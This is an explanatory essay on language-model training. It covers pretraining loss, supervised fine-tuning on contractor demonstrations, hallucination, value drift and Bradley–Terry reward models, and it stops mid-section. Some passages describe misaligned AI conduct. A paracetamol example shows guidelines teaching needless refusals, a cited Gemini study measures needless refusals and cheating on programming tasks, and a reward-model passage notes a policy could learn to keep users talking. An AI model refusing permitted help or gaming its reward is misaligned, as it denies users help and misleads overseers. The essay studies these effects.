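Researchers also disagree about whether these networks are models of how people process language. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that they can serve as model systems for studying it. In reply, Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, denies that they are cognitive models, using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr introduced. When someone adds up a bill, the computational level is the problem being solved, which is addition. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as carrying the one, and the implementation level is what happens in the neurons. A pocket calculator matches the person only at the computational level.

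Resnik considers the claim that language models are model systems clearly untrue at the level of implementation, poorly motivated at the algorithmic level and problematic even at the computational level, but is happy to use them as tools. Futrell and Mahowald concede that the differences in implementation are important, but answer that neural networks for vision turned out to have striking parallels with the visual system, and that recent work has found similarities between the design of language models and theories of working memory in reading. These similarities suggest hypotheses about the brain, which researchers would still need to test on people.

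Reading times offer one such test. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, which is the same quantity as the loss in pretraining, and people tend to read surprising words more slowly. If networks modelled readers' expectations, the networks with the lowest loss should predict reading times best. They do, but only up to a point. Millière cites Shain and colleagues (2022), who found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times significantly better than GPT-3, although GPT-3 is much better at predicting text.

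*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) gives the name "cognitivist assumption" to the idea that a network's probabilities approximate those of a reader's internal language model. The training loss doesn't imply this, because the p in the cross-entropy formula is a distribution over text, not a reader's expectations. Evidence from GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggests that a model can approximate the text distribution more closely while matching readers' expectations less well.

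### The people who wrote the text

People's beliefs and aims affect what they write. Jacob Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network can therefore predict text better by inferring what the writer is like. Andreas claims that language models do this in a narrow sense. They infer properties of a likely writer from the words so far, and these inferences shape the words that follow, much as a person's intentions would.

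The forum posts and reference pages from earlier show why the loss would encourage this. Suppose that 60 per cent of the reference pages, but only 5 per cent of the forum posts, mention a journal article before answering the knuckle question. Suppose also that, within each kind of source, the mention has no bearing on the answer. Given that 20 per cent of the text comes from reference sites, the chance that a page with such a mention is a reference page is

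(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75

The share of such pages that repeat the myth is 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 70, or 32.5 per cent. A network that used the hint would have an average loss of about 1.07 on these pages, while one that kept predicting 60/30/10 would have a loss of about 1.24. Working out who is probably writing therefore lowers the loss, even though nothing in training labels the source.

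*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, draws a broader conclusion. It compares a model such as GPT-3 to a simulator, and the characters in the model's text to the things being simulated. The laws of physics govern a person's behaviour without being a person or wanting anything, and a base model can likewise produce the words of a liar, a doctor or a child without being any of them. On this view, there is no single answer to whether a base model believes that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, because some of the writers it can imitate believe this and others do not.

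However, good prediction may require much less than this. In the worked example, the best possible network needs only one number about the source, 0.75, and doesn't need to represent what any writer believes or is trying to achieve. Predicting a long argument or a detective story might require more, but we can't infer how much more from a low loss. To find out, we have to look for an internal state that carries the information and then check that the network uses it, as in the grammar experiments.

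In an early experiment, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Józefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The value of a single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable, and fixing that value by hand made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews. This is good evidence that prediction can produce a usable representation of a reviewer's attitude, or at least of the review's tone, though liking or disliking a product is about the simplest attitude a writer can have.

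Other evidence is less direct. Ladyman and Nefdt discuss a network that Li and colleagues (2023) trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network seemed to represent the board internally, although it had received only lists of moves. If a network can recover a board from moves, perhaps it can recover a writer's state of mind from words. But other researchers think a collection of rules of thumb explains the result more simply. The analogy is also imperfect, because a text doesn't determine its writer's beliefs as completely as a list of moves determines the position on the board.

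Researchers have also given language models false-belief tests, in which one character moves an object while another is out of the room, and the model must say where the second character will look for it. Some models pass, but the tests appear in many published papers, so the models may have been trained on them. Van Duijn and colleagues (2023), cited by Ladyman and Nefdt, found that fine-tuned GPT models did better than base models and better than children aged seven to ten. They suggest that fine-tuning may have helped, in which case the scores reflect more than pretraining.

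Some text has no single writer for a network to infer. Dozens of people may have edited an encyclopedia article, and a program may have produced a page of share prices. The view that pretraining produces a model of authors fits a personal letter much better.

Where it does fit, a base model could represent much of what people want before any rater has compared two answers, because a letter of complaint or a request for advice shows what its writer wants. But the model would represent these as the wants of whoever seems to be writing. If the context suggests that the writer is a worried parent, the lowest-loss continuation is what worried parents tend to write next, whether or not reading it would help a worried parent.

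## Supervised fine-tuning: what demonstrations encode

A base model that matched the invented web text would tell 60 per cent of the people who asked about their knuckles that they may get arthritis. Supervised fine-tuning lowers that share using the same loss as pretraining, although developers usually count only the tokens of the answer. Only the data change, so by the same algebra, the lowest-loss network now matches the distribution of demonstrations. The lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning* (Welleck, 2025) describe this as learning to "imitate" the behaviour in a dataset.

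The demonstrations split 10/60/30 between the myth (A), the curt correct answer (B) and the fuller correct answer (C). The base model's loss on them is about 1.46. The slopes are +0.5 for A, −0.3 for B and −0.2 for C, so training lowers the score of the myth and raises the other two until the loss reaches 0.90. The myth's score falls only because the myth is rarer in the demonstrations than on the web; nothing in them marks it as false.

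Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains the model to imitate what a chosen group of people write when hired to answer as an assistant. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the person who wrote each prompt wanted, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. When the prompt came from a customer, the contractor had to guess what a stranger wanted and could be wrong.

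OpenAI, however, chose its final SFT model by the reward model's scores rather than by how well it predicted the contractors' demonstrations. After one pass through the training set, the SFT models began to get worse at predicting demonstrations outside it. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because further training improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings. The reward model was trained on preference comparisons, so those comparisons influenced InstructGPT before reinforcement learning began.

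### What a demonstration shows

A demonstration might show what its writer would say, what its writer thinks a good assistant should say, or what the guidelines require. These are often the same, and then the distinction matters little. They differ when, for example, a contractor writes a polite refusal because the guidelines require it but thinks it is needless.

Suppose the guidelines forbid advice about doses of medicine, and the prompt is "Can I take two paracetamol for a headache?" The contractor knows that two standard tablets are a normal adult dose and would tell a friend, "Yeah, two's fine." They think a good assistant should say yes, add that the daily limit is on the packet, and mention that people with liver disease should ask a doctor first. But they follow the guidelines and submit "I'm sorry, but I can't advise on medicines. A pharmacist will be able to help." This demonstration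 accurately reflects the guidelines but is misleading evidence of the contractor's own habits and opinions.

We can't learn from the refusal what the contractor thinks about paracetamol, even if they think a good assistant obeys its developer. In that case, the refusal does express their view of what the assistant should say, but only because they think it should obey.

The loss depends on what contractors write, whether or not they agree with the rule they are following. Suppose 100 contractors are told to refuse a request and each writes one response. If all 100 comply, the dataset contains 100 refusals, and the lowest-loss network is the same whether 70 of them find the rule silly or all of them think refusing is best. If 20 ignore the rule, the network learns to refuse 80 per cent of the time, just as it would if there were no rule and 80 per cent of the contractors favoured refusing.

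The difference matters when someone asks the finished model something new, such as how much coffee is too much. If the refusals came from a narrow rule about medicines, the model should answer, but if they came from a belief that assistants should keep out of health altogether, it should refuse. Both explanations fit the demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone don't determine how the model generalises.

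Guidelines don't cover everything either. No rule answers the knuckle question, so a contractor has to fall back on general instructions and their own judgement. The guidelines may also differ from what the people who wrote them want. InstructGPT's contractors had to put helpfulness first during training, although Ouyang and colleagues write that truthfulness and harmlessness are "what we really care about". Anyone who treats demonstrations as evidence of human preferences therefore has to explain why the contractors wrote them, which a file of prompts and answers doesn't record.

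### Weak demonstrators and serious mistakes

Suppose ten contractors each write a tenth of the answers to the knuckle question, and one of them believes the myth. The training file doesn't record who wrote each answer or how good the writer is. The lowest-loss network therefore matches the whole group rather than the best contractor, even if the other nine would all agree on who that is, and it repeats the myth 10 per cent of the time.

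Developers can partly avoid this problem when the model generates text. If the program always picks the most probable answer instead of drawing one at random, the model gives answer B every time and the mistaken contractor has no effect. But on a question that six of the ten contractors get wrong, the same setting makes the model wrong every time. Checking the demonstrations and deleting the bad ones is more reliable, but somebody has to know which ones are bad.

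The loss also penalises all token-level mistakes equally, although some are worse than others, a point that lecture slides from Stanford make about language modelling in general. Suppose a demonstration reads "It isn't linked to arthritis", with "isn't" treated as one token for simplicity. Two networks both give "isn't" a probability of 0.6, but one puts the other 0.4 on "is not" while the other puts it on "is", which would turn the sentence into the myth. Both have a loss of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, at that token.

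With unlimited demonstrations and a perfect network, this would do no harm, because the network would use each wording as often as the contractors do. Real networks train on a limited number of demonstrations and will inevitably make some errors, and nothing in the loss prioritizes fixing the dangerous ones.

A related complaint is that imitation penalises good answers that differ from the one the contractor wrote. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, calls this the diversity argument and isn't convinced by it, because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice. Goldberg gives more weight to the fact that demonstrations contain only positive examples. A careless teacher can mislead a learner by leaving out an important case, but the learner can discover the mistake if it can try answers and be told which are wrong. Optimising a reward provides this negative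 feedback, which is one reason it can beat imitation.

### Facts that the model does not hold

Contractors can also cause trouble by knowing more than the model. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who worked on InstructGPT, argued in a 2023 talk that correct demonstrations can teach a model to make things up, or hallucinate. As The Decoder, a technology news site, reports it, the argument goes roughly like this:

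1. In pretraining, a network stores many facts, which Schulman pictures as a graph of connected items.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the network a way of using that graph to produce answers.
3. Suppose a demonstration answers "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with "Sci-Fi". If the network has already stored this, it learns to output what it has stored.
4. Suppose another demonstration gives "Solo" as the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the network has not stored this, it learns to answer even when it doesn't know.
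5. Contractors usually can't tell what the network has stored, so they can't avoid writing demonstrations like the one about Han Solo.

Goldberg adds that the harm depends on how the network learns from the Han Solo answer. If it only memorises the answer, it gains one fact and little else changes. If it generalises, as developers want it to, it learns to produce a plausible film title whenever someone asks for one.

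Suppose a network has stored the answers to 70 of 100 questions, and well-informed contractors write demonstrations answering all 100. "I don't know" never appears in the demonstrations, so the network with the lowest loss gives it a probability of zero, even on the 30 questions where it would be the honest answer. In the knuckle case, a conscientious contractor might look up the research and write that a study of 215 people found no link. If the network has never learned about that study, it may learn only that health answers should cite a study, and invent one when it doesn't know of any.

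Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One reader thought the argument only works if fine-tuning doesn't change the facts the model has stored. If training adjusts every parameter, it could add the fact about Han Solo as it teaches the answer, much as pretraining would have. Another reader pointed out that InstructGPT's SFT models made things up less often than both the base models and the models after reinforcement learning.

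This second objection is weaker than it looks, because Ouyang and colleagues measured made-up facts on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a passage, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text. Schulman's argument concerns answers from memory, and a model can get better at sticking to a passage while getting worse at responding "I don't know" when it lacks the answer.

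*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tested a model's answers from memory while varying the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned these examples much more slowly than examples that agreed with what it already knew. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion to the number learned.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) measured accuracy on held-out questions during fine-tuning, with and without new facts in the training data. With new facts included, the model learned the question-and-answer format in the first one or two passes through the data, and its accuracy peaked at 93 per cent. Accuracy then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model began to learn the new facts. When the researchers removed those facts from the training data, accuracy stayed level.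 The drop therefore came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself.

This is good evidence that Schulman was right to worry about new facts, but it doesn't quite confirm the mechanism. Schulman predicted that a model would start guessing where it knows nothing, whereas a fall in held-out accuracy looks more like forgetting what it used to get right. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found a similar pattern with facts about individual people. During fine-tuning on new individuals, the model learned the new facts slowly, while its knowledge of the old individuals was quickly damaged. Mixing old facts back into the training data only partly helped.

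Other evidence is closer to the original argument. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes earlier work in which fine-tuned models, when they could not answer a question, imitated the answers their training data gave to unfamiliar questions, so confident training answers led to confident guesses. Both mechanisms are probably at work, and they need different remedies. Training examples that answer "I don't know" address the guessing but don't protect old facts.

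Such examples are also hard to write, because contractors would need to know what information the model lacks. Schulman suggested using demonstrations to show a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning to teach it when to do so. Developers face the same problem when they train one model to imitate another. Goldberg notes that a model that copies a better-informed one may learn to make up answers, or to decline questions it could have answered.

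*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper by Vempala with Adam Kalai and others at OpenAI, argues that pretraining also encourages false statements, before fine-tuning begins. For example, a network that has not learned a person's birthday can keep its loss low by spreading probability over all the possible dates, but when it writes, it has to pick one.

Vempala also blames post-training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as a wrong answer. If a right answer scores one point and everything else scores zero, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost half a point, the same guess would average −0.35, and the model would do better to abstain. This problem comes from the scoring, so it would remain even if contractors and models knew the same things.

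### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If demonstrations are a poor way to teach facts, they may mostly teach style. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for that later training. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and answers, some from question-and-answer forums and some written by hand. The prompts were varied, but the answers were all in the style of a helpful assistant.

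LIMA was a surprisingly good chatbot for its time. According to an expert-written answer in *OpenScholar* (2024), people judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57 per cent. If raters respond strongly to style, a preference test is a rather easy test for a hypothesis about style to pass.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested models on tasks such as mathematics and multi-step reasoning. Improvements in style and format levelled off after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts. But task scores kept rising with more examples, roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is performance, D is the number of examples and b is a constant that varies by case. If b were 10, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply performance by about 1.26. The researchers traced these gains mainly to better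 reasoning. They also found that post-training could teach a model facts that postdate its pretraining data. This is compatible with the experiments on hallucination, which showed that models can learn new facts from fine-tuning, but slowly and with a risk of more hallucination.

The line between manner and ability is not very sharp either. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the part of post-training that only restyles answers and added it to a base model. The base model alone tended to answer directly and sometimes wrongly. With the restyling, it opened with phrases such as "To find", set out its steps in order, and reached correct answers more consistently. Writing out one's working could be classed as a format or as a reasoning skill. The hypothesis seems to need a choice between the two, but its original wording leaves this open.

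*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on it. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that access to a pretrained model makes that program drastically shorter for many tasks. In experiments on mathematics, translation and following instructions, a program of a few kilobytes was sometimes enough for a pretrained model to perform strongly. In other cases, a model with only pretraining needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training cut this to less than a kilobyte, about the length of a long paragraph.

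On this definition, the evidence supports the hypothesis, but I would not call a change from gigabytes to a kilobyte superficial. A library catalogue adds no books, but most people could not find much without it. For the knuckle question, the most likely explanation is that the base model was trained on text describing the habit as harmless, and that demonstrations make it much more likely to write this. That effect still depends on the content of the demonstrations, because a thousand well-formatted answers that repeated common myths would teach the format just as well.

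### When a model's expressed values change

Demonstrations can also pass on opinions that nobody set out to teach. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked this through post-training in *Value Drifts* (2025). They took four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and fine-tuned each on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real people's conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains machine-generated instructions and answers.

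To measure the models' values, the researchers took 550 questions on 11 topics from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Each model answered every question five times at regular points in training, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o 92 per cent of the time. The drift in a stance is the change in its average probability between the start and end of a training stage.

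Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances early in training, often by a lot. When the 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9 per cent of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its probability of a neutral stance rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15. These changes resemble the data, in which about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca answers were supportive. People made both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the changes in stance were unintended.

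Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on two standard sets of preference comparisons, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT. DPO and SimPO adjust the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model. Bhatia and colleagues describe the resulting drift as minimal, which slightly understates it. With SimPO, support on climate change rose by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Most of the other changes they report were smaller.

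The comparisons may have contained little information about values, because the chosen and rejected answers usually took the same stance and differed in length or tone. A test of this explanation used generated pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answer always won, DPO raised the Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because its KL penalty kept the policy close to the SFT model. A weaker penalty allowed more drift. So comparisons can change a model's stances, but only if the answers differ in stance and the training method allows the policy to move away from the SFT model.

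A larger test supports the same conclusion. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the released models. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests for problems including unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this, and cautions that it may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

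Demonstrations can come from another model, known as the teacher, so we can't conclude that human demonstrators set these models' values. A follow-up from Google DeepMind traced some of Gemini's odd habits, such as doubting that the year was really 2026, to its teacher. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from another project. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but largely went away when the team used the other project's own answers.

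When the team dropped the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date, the habit hardly changed. When it kept those prompts and replaced Gemini's answers with the other project's, the habit disappeared. Gemini's other answers were apparently consistent enough with the habit for the model to pick it up. A teacher model may also have acquired its habits through reinforcement learning, in which case supervised fine-tuning passes on the effects of someone else's reward. For data like these, it may not make sense to ask what the writer thinks a good assistant should say, because the writer is itself a trained model.

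### What imitation and reinforcement learning generalise and forget

Researchers have also compared the two methods on tasks with checkable answers. The best-known comparison, by Chu and colleagues in 2025, has the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained a Llama model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. After supervised fine-tuning, the model did well on problems like those in training but badly when the rules or images changed. It handled those changes better after reinforcement learning with a reward for correct outcomes. Some supervised fine-tuning beforehand still helped, because it taught the model to follow instructions and answer in a stable format.

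Later work has cast doubt on the slogan. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that, with suitable data, ordinary supervised fine-tuning could generalise as well as reinforcement learning, or better. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the earlier studies used different conditions. Some left long worked solutions out of the demonstrations, and some trained only briefly. Many also measured whether a model kept its old abilities, which is different from whether it gained new ones.

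The two methods can also undo each other's effects. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), models generalised best early in supervised fine-tuning and then got worse. Reinforcement learning then recovered 99 per cent of the generalisation in one model and 85 per cent in another, though performance on the training task fell somewhat. The preprint still contains its drafting notes, so these figures deserve some caution.

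The evidence on forgetting is clearer. *RL's Razor* (2025) trained dozens of models with different settings and compared how much each gained on a new task with how much it lost on old ones. Gains from supervised fine-tuning consistently came with substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics, while reinforcement learning caused less. For both methods, the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model predicted forgetting well.

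The knuckle example suggests why. Suppose the task is to avoid the myth, and the base model starts at 60/30/10. A policy could drop A and keep B and C in their old ratio, giving 0/75/25. Its KL divergence from the base model would be ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If every demonstration happened to be C, the lowest-loss network would be at 0/0/100, with a divergence of ln 10, or about 2.30. Neither model repeats the myth, but imitation has moved the second much further from the base model, to match a style the task didn't require. Reinforcement learning works from the model's own answers, so it tends to find a solution near where it started.

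The source of the training answers may matter more than the training method. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites work in which supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the training answers were close to what the model would have written anyway. A contractor's demonstration usually isn't close, so the model has to learn that person's wording and habits along with whatever the demonstration was supposed to teach.

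## The reward model: how comparisons become one score

Comparing two answers is easier than writing a good one, which is part of the appeal of RLHF. But a preference comparison leaves out how much better the chosen answer was, and raters often disagree with one another. To turn thousands of these records into one score per answer, a reward model needs an assumption about how people choose. (Whether a choice expresses a preference at all is a separate question.)

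The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to prompt x. The chance that a rater chooses y₁ over y₂ is then

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

σ is the logistic function, which equals one half when the two scores are equal and approaches one as the gap grows. Suppose that in the knuckle example the myth (A) scores −1, the curt correct answer (B) scores 0 and the fuller one (C) scores 1. Raters will choose C over B with probability σ(1), or about 73 per cent, and C over A with probability σ(2), or about 88 per cent.

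The loss on a comparison is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With these scores, it is 0.31 if the rater picks C over B and 1.31 if the rater picks B. This is the same cross-entropy loss as in pretraining, applied to choices instead of tokens. If raters pick C over B in a fraction p of comparisons, the average loss on that pair is lowest when σ(r(C) − r(B)) = p.

### What the scores leave open

Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. Scores of 9, 10 and 11 predict the same choices as −1, 0 and 1, and three dangerous answers could have the same scores as three excellent ones. Ouyang and colleagues shifted InstructGPT's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero, but that is a convention. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because raters compare answers to the same prompt. If an answer about knuckles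 scores 3 and an answer about tax scores 1, the first user didn't necessarily get better help.

The size of a gap does mean something, but it comes from a surprising place. Solving the formula for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = ln [p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of comparisons that y₁ wins. A 73 per cent win rate gives a gap of 1, an 88 per cent win rate gives 2, and a 99 per cent win rate gives 4.6. The model reads strength of preference off inconsistency. If raters chose C over B every single time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the best gap would be infinite.

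This works well if people choose less consistently when they care less. But a rater who always makes the same choice might care a great deal or might just be breaking a tie the same way each time, and the choices alone don't show which. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes the point about voting in general that choices without noise don't show how strong a preference is.

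### Three assumptions and some hard cases

The Bradley–Terry model makes at least three assumptions about a rater:

- There is a single scale. Every answer has one score, and the rater's choice between any two answers depends on those scores.
- Other options make no difference. The odds of choosing C rather than B stay the same whatever else is on offer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this to an axiom of the psychologist Duncan Luce.
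- Noise is of one kind. Raters slip at random, and they slip less often when the gap is larger.

A single score per answer cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a rater picks B over A because it is true, C over B because it is kinder, and A over C because it is shorter, each time with probability 73 per cent. To match each probability, the reward model would have to score the preferred answer 1 point higher, but it can't do this for all three pairs because the gaps around a cycle must add up to zero. The best fit gives all three answers the same score, which predicts 50 per cent for every pair and omits the rater's clear preferences. The loss is then 0.69, whereas a model that could predict each pair separately would reach 0.58.

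InstructGPT's data could hardly have revealed such a cycle, because contractors ranked the answers, and a ranking can't put A above B, B above C and C above A.

Two answers can also be good in ways that are hard to compare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say there is a "preferential gap" when a person prefers neither option but doesn't regard them as equally good either. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish a gap from a tie. If B and C were exactly tied, improving B with a reference to the knuckle study should make the person prefer it, but it may not if the two are incomparable.

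Suppose a rater picks the improved B over plain B 88 per cent of the time but splits evenly between C and either version of B. No set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting scores predict that the improved B beats plain B 75 per cent of the time and beats C 63 per cent of the time. Both predictions are wrong, and the scores don't show that the rater found C hard to compare with B. The problem is not only theoretical, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. They suggest giving each answer several scores, or a range, instead of one number. Some pairs would then have no winner, which is a problem for training that pushes towards a higher score.

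The assumption about other options fits poorly when two answers are nearly identical. With more than two answers, Luce's axiom makes the chance of choosing each one proportional to e raised to its score. If B and C are the only options, B is chosen 27 per cent of the time. Adding a rewording of C with the same score lowers B's share to 16 per cent. But someone who wants the short answer, B, 27 per cent of the time will presumably still want it that often after the rewording is added.

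The assumption about noise works poorly when nearly all raters share a trivial preference. Suppose 99 raters in 100 choose a version of C that ends with a full stop over one that doesn't, though none of them much cares. The gap between the two scores is 4.6. The gap between C and the myth about joints is only 2, because 12 per cent of raters pick the myth, so the full stop affects the score more than twice as much as telling the truth does.

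Carelessness distorts the scale in the opposite direction. If raters click at random on a fifth of comparisons, no answer can win more than 90 per cent of the time, and the gap between two answers' scores can't exceed about 2.2. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects, anchoring and loss aversion among the systematic errors that a noise term doesn't capture. If raters consistently overrate confident answers, the reward model will learn to do the same, and more data will only reinforce the error.

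### Reward, or how good a choice was

Even if raters' choices did fit the formula, it would still be unclear what the score measured. When Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots, they treated it as a reward. They assumed that each moment of a clip had a value and that people preferred the clip with the higher total. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox and colleagues argued that people instead judge clips by how good the decisions in them were.

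*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with two clips from a task in which the agent loses one point per step. Both clips last two steps and total −2, so on the reward view people should have no preference between them. But in the first clip the agent makes the best possible moves, while in the second its moves leave it four points worse off than the best moves would have. Most people would surely pick the first.

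The quantity that separates the clips is the optimal advantage:

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s)

Q\* is the total reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. V\* is the total reward from acting as well as possible from s onwards. The advantage, Q\* minus V\*, is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed.

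In a conversation, the reply with the higher immediate reward can have the lower advantage. Suppose someone asks about cracking their knuckles, and the chatbot can either give answer C or ask whether the joint hurts. C is worth 2 points immediately and 1 later, for a total of 3, while the question is worth nothing immediately but leads to advice worth 5. Measured against the best total of 5, C has an advantage of −2 and the question has an advantage of 0, so a rater who thinks ahead will prefer the question.

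The 2022 paper found that regret described people's actual choices better than summed reward did, and that learning from the same human data worked better with the regret model. It left tests in deep learning to later work, so its evidence doesn't come from people comparing chatbot answers.

It often doesn't matter if developers learn an advantage and call it a reward. A policy that picks the highest-scoring answer at each turn still does the right thing, because the advantage already takes the future into account. But if a program adds up scores over a conversation, the arbitrary constant in them matters. Adding 10 to every score leaves the fit unchanged but makes each extra turn raise the total, so the policy would learn to keep the user talking. Subtracting 10 would teach it to end the conversation early.

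Knox and colleagues saw this kind of effect in small simulated grid worlds. In 75 of 1,080 runs, treating the learned score as a reward changed how well the agent did. In 73 of those, they could predict which use of the score would do better from whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop and whether the task was one it ought to finish. The simulated raters chose by regret, so the runs can show what follows if the regret model is true, but they can't show whether it is.

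The problem did not arise for InstructGPT because each episode of its reinforcement learning ended after one answer. On the reward view, that is an odd way to train a system for conversation, since it ignores everything that happens after the reply. Knox and colleagues point out that on the advantage view it needs no special justification, and that the code is the same either way. When an answer ends the exchange, the two views also predict the same choices, because there are no later turns to consider. The dispute therefore matters much more for a long conversation than for a single question about knuckles.

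Later work has complicated the regret view. The chatbot's question about pain is the best move only if the chatbot handles the reply well. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) separates the optimal advantage, which assumes the best choices afterwards, from negative regret, which depends on what the current chatbot would do next. If it would handle the reply badly and earn 1 point instead of 5, the question's negative regret is −4, which makes it a poor choice. A rater could be assuming either future. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models directly, on the grounds that raters compare an answer with better ones they imagine. That is plausible, but the score then depends on what the rater imagines as well as on the answer.

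*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce this mismatch by changing how people choose. Its experiments train people or change the question they answer, with the aim of making their choices fit the assumed preference model. The model then serves less as a description of how raters choose and more as a standard for their choices.

### Noise in one rater and disagreement between raters

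Actual raters disagree a lot, though the explanation so far has assumed one rater, or many who think alike. The 73 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's contractors isn't unusual. The separate group who produced no training data reached 77 per cent, and Ouyang and colleagues report 73 per cent, plus or minus four points, for the researchers on Stiennon and colleagues' earlier summarisation project.

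These agreement rates limit how accurate a reward model can be, because it makes the same prediction for every rater. If raters split in the same ratio on every comparison, 73 per cent agreement would mean a split of about 84 to 16 (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), and a perfect reward model would be right 84 per cent of the time. If raters instead agreed completely on some comparisons and split evenly on the rest, a perfect model would be right 73 per cent of the time.

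Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4 per cent of choices by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent by raters in the group left out. The small drop is good evidence that the scores also predict the choices of similar raters. Whether 72.4 per cent is close to the highest accuracy possible depends on how the raters' disagreement is spread across comparisons, which can't be worked out from an average agreement rate.

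It also doesn't reveal what kind of disagreement it is. Imagine two groups of 100 raters who compare C with B:

- In one group, everyone mildly prefers C and picks it 73 per cent of the time, depending on mood and attention.
- In the other, 73 people always pick C and 27 always pick B.

If each rater makes one comparison, both groups produce about 73 votes for C, and the reward model gives C a lead of 1 in both cases. Two raters drawn at random from either group also agree equally often, about 61 per cent of the time. The only way to tell the groups apart is to ask the same people again. Members of the wavering group would repeat their choice about 61 per cent of the time, while members of the divided group always would. InstructGPT's data mostly had one rater per comparison.

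Giving everyone C is the right policy for the wavering group, but in the divided group it gives 27 people the answer they always reject.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats both cases as "hidden context", which is anything that affects a choice but isn't among the reward model's inputs. It can be the rater's identity, a passing error or the instruction the rater was following. The paper works out how the reward model averages over all of it, as it has to.

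### Pooled comparisons as an election

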